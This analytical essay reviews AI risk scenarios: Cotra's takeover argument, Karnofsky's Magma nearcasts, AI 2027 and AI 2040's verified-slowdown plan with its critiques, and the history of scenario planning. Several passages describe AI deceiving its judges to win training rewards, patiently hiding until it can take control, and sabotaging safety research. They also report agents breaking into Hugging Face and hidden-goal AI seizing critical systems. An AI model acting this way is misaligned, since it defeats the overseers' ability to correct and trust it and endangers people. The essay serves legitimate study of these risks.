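Cotra argues that if all three hold, an AI takeover is more likely than not. Training makes Alex a good planner with a broad understanding of the world, including how Magma trains and judges it. The judges make mistakes, so the highest-scoring behaviour is sometimes a deception they fail to notice. Training therefore pushes Alex towards appearing safe at all times while misleading people when that raises its score, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". This does limited harm in the laboratory. But once Magma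 has put many copies of Alex to work on research, people understand less and less of what the copies are doing. Taking control then becomes the best way to secure high scores, or to achieve most other goals. If Magma catches and penalises an early attempt, Alex may learn only to be more patient.

Cotra assumed that companies would behave like this to find out what would happen if nobody took more than the obvious precautions, so that others could work out what extra precautions have to achieve. She did not believe that companies would necessarily behave this way. She also thought transformative AI was more likely to arrive through slower progress, with companies using many specialised models and continuing to train them in use, so that there would be no clear line between laboratory and deployment.

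The most doubtful step is inferring a system's motives from the behaviour that scores well in training. Training selects for such behaviour, but several different dispositions could produce the same behaviour during training. A system that seeks high scores and one that sincerely tries to do what its supervisors want will mostly act alike until the judges make a mistake. How often judges make mistakes, and how strongly training responds to them, are empirical questions that the story can't settle.

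### Magma's year of grace

Karnofsky keeps Magma and its training method but lets the company be careful. Its leaders have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within a year. They can also delay deployment by 6 to 24 months without expecting a rival to release something similar and less safe, either because Magma is well ahead or because its nearest rivals are just as cautious. AI already has many commercial uses, but it can't yet automate science, and the world economy is growing by less than 30% a year. Researchers still can't see much of what happens inside a model.

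These assumptions fit together only if decades' worth of change happens very quickly, because the world still looks familiar a year or so before transformative AI. Karnofsky concedes that this is a key way reality will probably differ from his scenario. But he says it is easier to think clearly about one momentous decision than about, say, a company's twentieth decision in a year to release a slightly more dangerous model. He would start with the single decision and generalise afterwards. He adds that if AI does arrive early, it will probably also arrive more suddenly.

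The reply is reasonable, but the easiest case to picture can mislead people about who matters. In a story with one company and one launch, the company's leaders seem to determine the outcome, whereas in a slower transition it might depend on regulators, customers and hundreds of small choices. Some advice also fails to generalise. A company can do an extraordinarily thorough audit before one launch, but perhaps not before each of twenty. The two readers who replied to Karnofsky thought scenarios like his were useful, but still warned that "such stories will be taken too seriously".

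Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, describes Magma's position as a choice between two risks. If Magma deploys its system, the system may have goals nobody intended ("action risk"). If it holds back, someone less careful may deploy one instead ("inaction risk"). He therefore wants Magma to build systems that are safe enough to use, then use them to reduce the danger from other developers' systems. Aligned systems could find security holes, speed up safety research, or help governments monitor dangerous projects.

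His precautions include more accurate feedback, tests in situations unlike those of training, tight security, and a variety of AI systems that check one another's work. Two pieces of his advice are less obvious. If an audit catches a system deceiving its supervisors, Magma should conclude that its methods are failing, look for better ones, and warn other companies, rather than just penalise the behaviour and carry on. It should also start slow projects early, such as developing a secure operating system, which takes far longer than patching a particular hole.

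Even with so much held fixed, the odds of an AI takeover remain very uncertain. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put them below 10% or above 90% in this scenario. In *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, the two readers gave a range for each of their forecasts, to show how far a few months of full-time thought might move it. They were more doubtful than Karnofsky that people could judge disputes between AI systems, because debates between humans don't reliably favour the truth. Karnofsky thinks most of his measures would fail if the systems suddenly became far more capable than whoever was supervising them.

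### Who else has to act

Even if Magma has a safe system, it has to decide when to release it and to whom. Karnofsky addressed this question in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022), which adds a second imaginary organisation, the IAIA. The IAIA tracks transformative AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private non-profit to an international agency backed by a treaty.

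He divides events into three phases. In the first, nobody yet has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma works on safety, protects its model from theft, makes deals with competitors to reduce the pressure to race, and publishes evidence about the risks. The second phase begins when Magma has such a system but others might still deploy something dangerous. Magma and the IAIA then spread safe systems and defensive tools widely, while Magma tries to keep its own systems ahead. In the third, the risk of misaligned AI is low, and the main worry is what people will do with AI that obeys them.

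In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky says that if this isn't enough, the IAIA might urge governments to suppress dangerous AI projects, if necessary by cyberattack or a credible threat of military force. As a last resort, Magma might deploy a system that has a real chance of causing catastrophe, because other systems would be worse. Karnofsky wants a high bar for this, since whoever makes the decision will be biased towards thinking that the world is better off if they act first.

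The practical lesson for people in 2022 was that safety also depends on companies and governments, so independent researchers cannot just solve a technical problem and hand over the solution. Companies need security and ways of cooperating. Governments can act faster if someone has already worked out the details of a policy and there are officials who understand it.

The caution and competition frames still conflict, and Magma's deals with competitors belong to the first while its efforts to stay ahead belong to the second. Karnofsky's two readers proposed leaning further towards caution, with the leading companies agreeing to deploy whichever system is best aligned, whoever built it. In their example, one firm has a 10% chance of producing a well-aligned system and another has a 4% chance. Suppose the first firm has a test that passes every aligned system and a fifth of the misaligned ones.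 Its own system has a 72% chance of failing. If it fails, the firm should prefer to give the other firm a chance, though both should prefer to wait if they can. The nearcast replaces a vague disagreement between the frames, which it doesn't settle, with questions about how close the rivals are, how careful they are, and how good the tests are.

Karnofsky assumes that Magma and the IAIA are competent, well-meaning and trust each other. He drops this assumption in *Success without dignity*, which imagines that the field of AI safety stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. Even then, he thinks humanity would have more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

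His reasoning bears on the doubtful step in Cotra's argument. A model that has learned from a huge amount of human writing may already have a concept like "do what my supervisor is hoping for". A little reinforcement might then be enough to make the model act on it, particularly if basic audits make deception hard for a system of roughly human ability. Aligned systems could come to outnumber misaligned ones and do much of the remaining safety work. Karnofsky considers three main objections: AI may quickly outgrow its supervisors, human-level ability may bring dangerous ambitions, and a few misaligned systems may be able to defeat many aligned ones. He thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right, but it could still be likely that at least one is. If each had a 40% chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 78%.

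Still, the remaining 22% is enough to support his argument against despair. If success doesn't require a miracle, many ordinary kinds of work can improve the odds, such as security, standards, clear communication and good relations with regulators. People who think success depends on a brilliant new idea would neglect most of this work.

### The assumptions in 2026

Others have since reused Magma. In Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, the company is within a few months of the frontier in early 2025. It expects AI to be able to automate AI research and development within three years at most, and thinks vastly superhuman AI could follow within another year. This is the sort of repetition Karnofsky hoped for, and Magma no longer has the comfortable lead he assumed. But because someone else chose the new assumptions, it is hard to tell how much of the difference reflects a change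 in the world.

The lead seems to have shrunk. When Artificial Analysis revised its combined index of model tests in September 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place. Such rankings cover only released models, so a company could be further ahead in private. Even so, no company can count on 6 to 24 months of delay just because it is ahead. Karnofsky's other source of delay, rivals who are equally careful, is therefore more important than it was in his scenario. His advice about deals, shared evidence and outside monitoring still applies, but his advice to stay ahead is now harder to follow and more likely to speed up the race. METR's examination of Anthropic's internal data resembles a small, voluntary version of what the IAIA would do.

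Training has changed too, mostly in the direction that worried him. In *Success without dignity* he took some comfort from the most capable models having had only "tiny amounts of reinforcement learning". He guessed that companies would later train more on the outcomes of long tasks, which makes it easier to reward deception by mistake. By August 2026 reinforcement learning was so central that OpenAI's decisions about slowing down were largely about which reinforcement learning runs to stop. This weakens the case for success by luck. It also makes the advice to give accurate feedback more important, though following it now partly means checking automatic scoring as well as human judges.

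There has also been no single moment when a company knew it was a year from transformative AI and had to decide what to do. AI systems are already helping to build their successors before anyone has shown that they are reliably aligned, so Karnofsky's first two phases overlap. His advice to use AI for safety research still applies, but a company needs standing rules for how much to trust its systems at each stage more than it needs a plan for launch day. Forethought likewise prioritizes automating safety research, and possibly preparing a coordinated slowdown, if AGI arrives before the main institutions have changed much. If AI transforms the economy first, governments may struggle to keep up, and it is harder to predict which issues they will face.

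The companies have also shown that they will sometimes pause training. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI was pausing training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned release of another model.

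Cotra's assumption that companies race ahead without pausing is therefore too strong, as she suspected it might be. Karnofsky had suggested that a few alarming incidents short of catastrophe could make companies and regulators much more cautious, and this has partly come true for companies. But the completed pauses lasted only weeks, and competition still limits them. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead. A company can patch a known security hole in two weeks, but it has to start work on the slower measures on Karnofsky's list before an incident makes it pause.

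## Single detailed scenarios: AI 2027 and AI 2040

Karnofsky's nearcasts centre on one company at one moment, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo writes a dated, chronological account of the years before and after such a moment. He first did this in a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given while he wrote 2023, and so on up to 2026. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond but "chickened out", as he put it when he introduced the sequel, *AI 2027*, which he wrote with Lifland and colleagues.

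At each step, the author asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone is already doing what best serves their interests, given what everyone else is doing. Suppose a company in the story has a valuable model and poor security. A rival government with good hackers has a reason to steal the model, so the author has to include the theft or explain what prevents it.

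The drawback is that early mistakes cause later ones. If the author gives a company too many chips in 2025, its models will be too capable in 2026 and governments will react too soon in 2027.

### The making of AI 2027

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose team spent more than a year on the sequel. His co-author Eli Lifland described the work in an August 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024, Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

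Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are structured role-plays, and on comments from more than 100 people. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance.

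The authors also published separate forecasts of computing power, AI timelines, takeoff and the goals of AI systems. Lifland told AXRP that the story was only partly based on these forecasts. The authors forecast computing power early and copied the numbers into the story. For the AI systems' goals, they listed several hypotheses and used the one they found most likely. They finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts late, when moving the story to 2028 or halving the speed of takeoff would have required a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise these two forecasts mainly explained reasoning the authors had already done. The year in the title therefore came mostly from their judgement rather than the timelines model.

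### The story

AI 2027 begins in mid-2025, when AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. China, which has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, starts pooling its researchers and chips around one company, DeepCent. In January 2027, OpenBrain's new model, Agent-2, triples the pace of algorithmic progress, and in February China steals it.

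Over the rest of 2027, AI advances from automating programming to superintelligence and develops goals that nobody intended. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and somebody leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. With China only months behind, a committee of company and government leaders votes on whether to slow down.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on. Its AI builds successors that share the AI's goals, spreads through the government, and directs the construction of robots that build more robots. In 2028 the US and China make a deal that appears to end the arms race, but both countries' AI systems are misaligned. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer kind of system, which turns out to be aligned.

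Kokotajlo and colleagues warned that their story was much better grounded through 2026 than afterwards. Until then they could mostly extend existing trends, but from 2027 AI's own contribution to research changes those trends. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. They thought this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. The most alarming events, including the theft, the vote and the biological weapon, all happen in the less certain period after 2026.

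### Detail and likelihood

Lifland told AXRP that the authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. On the main questions, such as the date, misalignment and the government's involvement, they tried to write what they thought most likely. On smaller questions, they had to choose some details they thought unlikely. For example, the AI systems in the story come to value the usual instrumental aims, such as resources and survival, for their own sake. Lifland recalls that the authors gave this hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, but every other specific goal seemed unlikely too.

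An author who always chooses the most likely next event will write a story that is too calm. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary, such as a war or a major scientific surprise. The author would never include one, although the chance of at least one in three years is 67%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may have erred in this direction, but he also knows that critics can easily mock any particular wild event, because it probably won't happen.

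The year in the title is also easy to misread. When the team began writing, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, so he thought it as likely to arrive by then as later. By publication his median was 2028, he told Lawfare, a legal and policy site, in August 2026. According to Lifland, everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. The most likely year can come before the median. For example, someone might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2029, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is 25%.

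A scenario like this can show that a path is coherent. If each event gives the people involved a believable reason to take the next step, it is wrong to say that nobody can describe how AI might take over. But the scenario doesn't establish how likely the path is, because that depends on all the other paths, and the authors have written only two.

### Scenario scrutiny

Lifland told AXRP that the authors wrote a second ending to show which decisions might separate success from disaster, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. In the published version, they are lucky that a delay of a few months is enough to align the AI. They tried for some time to write a good ending for a world in which alignment takes longer, but they couldn't make the necessary international politics seem realistic. They learned from this that international politics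 was the weakest part of their hopes, though writers who know more about diplomacy might be able to write such an ending.

They have since turned this experience into a test for policy proposals, which they call scenario scrutiny. Someone who proposes a policy has to write a plausible, detailed scenario in which it makes the world better. In AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the authors list six faults that this can expose:

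- Applause lights, or appeals to values that nobody opposes. "Democratic, multinational development of AGI" sounds good, but its advocates may have no idea who would do what.
- Bad analogies. Retraining helped workers in earlier waves of automation, but AGI may also be able to do the jobs they retrain for.
- Unexamined consequences. If America beats China to AGI by a year, does it spend that year sabotaging China's projects, selling China access, or just enjoying the growth?
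- Optimistic assumptions, especially that people will ignore their incentives. Countries that wanted to race before signing a treaty will probably look for ways out of it.
- Inconsistencies within a plan, or between the plan and its author's predictions.
- Missing the main problem. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain may lose control of its AI if it continues and will lose its lead if it stops. A law that makes AI companies liable for harm does little to resolve this.

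The authors acknowledge that the last example is open to dispute. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI may have good reason to want a liability law, and a modest policy doesn't have to solve everything. The authors think the test works best for grand plans.

The equilibrium question has limits too. One reader objected that it fails for leaders who act out of ego or on a whim. The authors had already noted that people may be ignorant or fail to coordinate, and they ask only that a scenario explain why someone acts against their own interests. That standard is fair but easy to meet, since a leader's mood can explain almost any decision.

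### A pause that needed a machine

While drafting their scenario, the team wanted the US and China to agree to pause AI development before either country had a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. Both governments might sign because they fear losing control of AI.

During the pause, each government knows that it could gain a great deal by continuing AI development in secret, and that its rival could too. Suppose a government values an undetected lead at 10 points and honest compliance at 0, and would lose 5 points if its rival caught it cheating. If *p* is the probability of getting caught, cheating has a higher expected value than complying unless 5*p* > 10(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above two-thirds to deter cheating. The pause will last only if each side can see fairly reliably what the other's chips are doing.

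When they reached this point, the authors realised that much of the technology for doing so did not exist. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander says it would take one to two years to get ready, so the work would have to begin well before the superhuman coder was due, when fewer politicians would see a need for it. The authors went back and added an earlier crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production. Writing the scenario also changed the policies they wanted governments to pursue now.

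An arms control expert could have said without any scenario that a treaty needs verification, but the scenario added a deadline. The lesson about verification may hold even if very little else in the story comes true, because almost any agreement to limit AI would need some way to check compliance.

Passing the test isn't enough to make a policy good. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits when bidding for a contract. The client should insist on seeing one but shouldn't hire the builder just for having drawn it. The authors also admit four costs:

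- Readers can't tell from the story which details matter or how confident the author is in them, so they may argue about trivia.
- Busy officials can take in a list of principles faster than a story.
- Writers can become more confident by being concrete, even though they have glossed over the parts they don't understand.
- Writers can fix on one future and recommend policies that work only there. The authors consider this perhaps the biggest risk, partly because people tend to think an event more likely when they can easily imagine it.

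To address the last problem, the authors recommend writing many scenarios with different starting conditions. This takes a lot of work if each is as detailed as theirs, but they say even a one-page scenario is better than none.

### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, after most of another year's work, the team published *AI 2040: Plan A*. This time the scenario was a recommendation. The AI Futures Project explains in its announcement, *AI 2040*, that in the scenario the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

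In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner has five broad options, which Kokotajlo described to Lawfare. Under Plan D, the default, companies race ahead as fast as they can. Under Plan C, the US gives up some of its lead by delaying development for a few months. Plan B adds measures to hold China back, from strict export controls to sabotage or military strikes. Plan S shuts down the development of more advanced AI. The authors prefer Plan A, a verified slowdown agreed with China.

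The US and China first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The new and recovered chips all go into data centres that both countries can inspect. Companies then have to publish how they train their models and what they learn, or "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it to Axios' *First look*. This lets outsiders judge whether the work is safe and helps companies in other countries catch up, which spreads power more widely.

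In the early 2030s, both countries let AI capabilities grow at the same rate. In the middle of the decade, they pause AI development when systems roughly match the best human experts. They keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres and use them for alignment research. Around 2040, once people are confident that they have aligned AI, they give it control over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. No one builds superintelligence until after this handover.

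Even during this slowdown, life would change very fast by ordinary standards. Countries agree to cap economic growth at one doubling a year. According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and most people live well on a "citizens' dividend". The authors don't want to go much slower, because they expect the deal to break down eventually. They estimate that China could do a lot with the 1.5% of chips it might hide, but would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence with them.

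Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors see a 5–20% chance of Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo's own estimate rose from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, while his estimate for Plan D fell from 30% to 20%. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A. His figures imply about a 15% chance (0.18 × 0.85) that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe. The exact events in the scenario are far less likely.

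The scenario also exempts America from its own test. As Astral Codex Ten explains, America makes wise choices by assumption, while other countries follow their incentives and try to thwart it when that benefits them. This is a sensible way to find out whether China might accept the deal, but it can't show that America would propose the deal or keep to it under several presidents. Kokotajlo regrets that hardly anything important happens on the American side before the deal, and he now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to follow.

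### If the deal breaks down

Tom Davidson makes probably the most serious criticism of Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The deal limits progress in software while the world keeps building chips. Davidson calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, anyone who then let AI improve itself would have far more chips, so the "intelligence explosion" that Plan A postpones would be much faster.

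How much faster depends on how far research speeds up with more chips. Davidson uses an estimate, which he attributes to the authors, that ten times the computing power makes the explosion about five times faster. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a figure of about three. For an explosion that would originally have taken a year, this makes a large difference:

| Speed-up from ten times the computing power | If the deal fails in 2033 | If the deal fails in 2040 |
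|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 3 times | 41 days | 4.5 days |

Even the slower figures would leave governments very little time to act.

To address this problem, the authors propose "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let either country quickly destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. The chips could contain kill switches. As a cruder safeguard, America could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A could work without this arrangement but would be riskier. If the deal collapsed, frightened governments might attack data centres anyway, and he would rather they could do so without starting a world war.

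Forethought doubts that governments could detect cheating and respond within days. Davidson worries more that they might choose not to respond. If America cheats, China can destroy American data centres, knowing that America will destroy China's in return, or it can keep its own and join the race. Fear of retaliation, which discourages a first strike with nuclear weapons, would here discourage the punishment that is supposed to enforce the deal. To stop America from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by the 2030s would, together with the data centres, make up most of the physical economy.

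Davidson sympathises with Plan A overall but leans towards a version in which countries stop building chips and let software improve slowly. If that went badly, they could start building chips again, whereas nobody would want to demolish a decade's worth of factories. His version has its own drawbacks, because spies can steal software more easily than hardware, and larger models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller ones that don't. He isn't sure which version is better, but his argument from flexibility is a good one because it doesn't depend on knowing that.

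### Rules, motives and privacy

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has detailed rules for detecting and destroying computing power but almost none for settling disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the US president phones Xi Jinping. They shout, bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. The critic asks whether the plan is to settle disputes through repeated standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

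Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose, that they would welcome a better proposal, and that even this loose arrangement would improve on the status quo. He may be right that the world would be safer with the deal than without it, but the critic's point is also about whether anyone would sign it. A government that gives a rival the power to shut down much of its economy will want to know what happens before the rival uses that power. Experts might argue for weeks about whether an AI project had become dangerous, unlike a missile launch, which radar can detect.

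In *AI 2040*, China wants the deal partly because it is losing. The critic puts America's lead in AI at about eight months and isn't convinced that China will fall further behind or would see such a gap as fatal. China already leads in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots. Kokotajlo conceded that his argument would be much weaker if China caught up or failed to see the danger, but added that America would then have more reason to want a deal. There would still be a case for a deal, but not necessarily for the one in the scenario, since America would be bargaining from a weaker position.

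The critic's third objection concerns privacy. Inspectors would have physical access to the data centres that handle almost everyone's AI queries, at a time when people use AI for nearly everything. Under the plan, the equivalent of at most 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips worldwide could run queries with a firm promise that nobody keeps the data, compared with 100 billion without one. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that customers' conversations would be no more exposed than they are today. In his reply to the critic, he argued that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, and that Plan A would still work with far more private computing. If so, raising the limit could remove much of the objection.

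### Forecasts and hopes

Some people reject Plan A because they don't accept its premises. Timothy B. Lee finds it so implausible that he hardly knows where to start, because he doubts that superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks alignment is too hard for the plan to work as written. He expects that people and AI systems working together would settle on wrong answers, though the attempt might produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to choose Plan S. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects these responses and many others. The scenario can't settle these disagreements about superintelligence and alignment, because it assumes its authors' views on both.

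Others object to the format. Séb Krier, who once worked on AI for the UK government, argues that readers have to accept a scenario's assumptions to discuss it. He also argues that a scenario mixes description, prediction and recommendation into one story, whose detail can make it seem more coherent than it is, and he thinks it is easy to design one that favours a particular outcome. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the team found this very difficult, because ideas they liked kept conflicting with other parts of the plan. Their verification problem is one example. But the team was checking the plan against its own beliefs about AI, so a mistaken belief they all shared could have survived every draft.

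The authors largely concede that they mix assumptions with predictions. Richard Ngo, who helped to criticise drafts, had made a similar complaint in an essay called "Selective Optimism", and the authors wrote a supplement to separate the two. The distinction matters most for the Consortium, the group of governments that runs the deal. In the story it consistently makes good decisions about which research to ban and when to pause. If the authors predict this, they need to explain why hard bargaining between rival governments would produce such good decisions. If they only hope for it, the Consortium's success in the story is no evidence that the plan would work.

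## Sets of contrasting scenarios

Kokotajlo's team recommends writing many scenarios with different starting conditions, so that nobody fixes on a single future. Scenario planners start with a handful of short, contrasting stories and ask how a policy or business plan would fare in each. Many refuse to say which story is most likely.

### From nuclear war to oil

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the 1950s, when people used it for military planning, public policy and business strategy. One of its pioneers was Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND who thought through what a nuclear war would be like and how America could improve its chances of surviving one. In 1961 he helped found the Hudson Institute, a think tank where he later had multinational companies explore possible business environments in a similar way.

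Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, planners at the oil company Shell, took part in an exercise there in 1967. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, describes the two scenarios they brought back. In the "Belle Epoque", growth continued and multinationals came to dominate world trade. In the "world of internal contradictions", oil ran short for political reasons, governments took charge of the market, and the big oil companies declined.

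Wack also tried the method at Shell's French subsidiary. He combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, to get four scenarios. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that this produced only obvious and conflicting strategies. Shell's top managers reacted similarly to a later set of scenarios. They found the numbers reasonable but could not tell what to do about them.

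Wack concluded that planners should first work out what is already settled. If heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, they can predict flooding at the foot of the Himalayas within two days, and further downstream a few days later. To find the equivalent for oil, his team compared each exporting country's reserves with its ability to spend the income. No country had plenty of both. Saudi Arabia had the oil but couldn't usefully spend the money, while Indonesia needed the money but had far less oil. So no exporter had a good reason to pump as much as importers expected to buy. By 1973 Wack regarded a steep price rise as certain, although he didn't know when it would come.

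Some of his scenarios were meant to show managers how much would have to go right for their optimism to be justified. In the "three-miracles" scenario, oil stayed plentiful because of enormous discoveries, exporters willing to deplete their fields for the benefit of consumers, and no wars or accidents. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of large enough discoveries at 30% in each oil province. With four provinces and independent odds, the chance of succeeding in all of them would be 0.8%.

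The price shock came in late 1973, about two years earlier than in the scenarios, and the method became famous. *Ghost in a Shell* attributes much of this fame to myth-making by Wack and his followers. It also presents the scenarios as a way for Shell to influence British and American policymakers by alerting them to the threat from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. By Wack's own account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. The planners understood the oil market well, but this is weak evidence that scenarios improve a company's decisions.

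### The usual steps

Methods vary, but most planners do something like the following. Suppose an education ministry is considering a retraining programme for office workers.

1. **Choose the decision.** The ministry wants to know how many places to fund, and for which jobs.
2. **List the driving forces,** such as wages, the price of computing, employment law and public trust in AI.
3. **Pick the critical uncertainties,** the factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course is unknown. The number of 18-year-olds in 2035 matters too, but they have already been born, so it belongs in every story.
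4. **Combine the uncertainties,** and drop combinations that make no sense.
5. **Write a story** for each combination worth keeping.
6. **Test strategies against each story.** This resembles scenario scrutiny, except that the policy has to face several worlds and its author doesn't get to choose a convenient one.

The fourth step is the hardest. Six uncertainties with three possible states each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and a typical report keeps about five. Because 729 combinations are too many to consider carefully, planners often compare the states two at a time, a technique called morphological analysis. They have only 135 pairs to check, and each impossible pair eliminates 81 combinations.

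Checking for consistency alone rarely reduces hundreds of possible worlds to five, so someone has to choose which of the remaining ones to develop into scenarios. Wack came to think that even the six scenarios he showed Shell's managers in 1972 were far too many. Kilian and colleagues, whose work Convergence Analysis reviews, had 14 uncertainties with more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers. This is less arbitrary than picking favourites, but the clusters are no more reliable than the expert expectations they describe.

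### AI Scenarios 2030

The British government has applied the method to AI twice. Its Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and officials, produced the first set of scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. It chose five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Taking two extremes of each gave 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13 by removing the implausible and incoherent ones, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

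The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps the earlier method but rewrites the evidence and the stories. It also makes job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. It scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, and again presents five scenarios.

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | What sets it apart | Nearest scenario from 2023 |
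|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, few lost jobs, small economic gains | AI Disappoints |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Freely available models nearly match the best, and criminals use them too | AI Wild West |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, and the economy booms | None |
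| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | AI replaces many office workers, and most profits go abroad | AI Disrupts the Workforce |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Countries race, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems | AI on a Knife Edge, merged with Unpredictable Advanced AI |

The new sixth uncertainty is most useful for comparing the third and fourth scenarios, in which AI is about equally capable. In Augmented Growth, most workers' real wages rise. In Transformation Economy, competition from AI holds down wages and employment, so people spend less and growth is weaker. A finance ministry that relies on income tax would do well in Augmented Growth and badly in Transformation Economy, where it would also struggle to tax the profits of foreign AI companies. The ministry couldn't tell which scenario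 it was heading for from AI test scores alone.

Officials also now think AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, so even the lowest capability score describes systems substantially better than those of 2026. The most dangerous scenario has become more dangerous. AI on a Knife Edge scored 4 out of 5 for safety, while its successor, Take-Off, scores 1.

None of the scenarios includes new UK government policy, so that departments can add their own and see what changes. This makes the scenarios more useful for testing policies, but less believable. In Transformation Economy, for example, AI displaces a large proportion of cognitive workers and the government introduces no new policy in response.

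### Five scenarios and ten endings

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios using two variables. One is whether automated research makes AI advance rapidly or progress is gradual. The other is whether one dominant actor controls development or several compete. The scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each splits into two endings.

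The two headline variables are a guide for readers, and with two values each they would give only four scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations says it began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 possible combinations. One question is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict advanced AI.

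Staff then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers. For example, they dropped worlds in which the American and Chinese governments race but AI can't speed up AI research at least threefold, because they doubted that governments would make AI a national security priority without such a speed-up. Taken literally, the four rules they describe remove 302 combinations and leave 210. Staff reduced these to about ten by grouping similar worlds, so most of the narrowing depended on their judgement of which differences matter.

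The rules are open to dispute. One excludes worlds in which a developer is at least a year ahead of all competitors and America is less than a year ahead of China, unless there is an international agreement. This makes sense if the leading developer is American, but it also excludes worlds in which a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone, which European policymakers might well want to read about. Another rule excludes worlds in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. Staff left these out because they thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because they thought such worlds unlikely. A reader who doesn't know this could easily conclude that publishing powerful models always leads to large-scale misuse.

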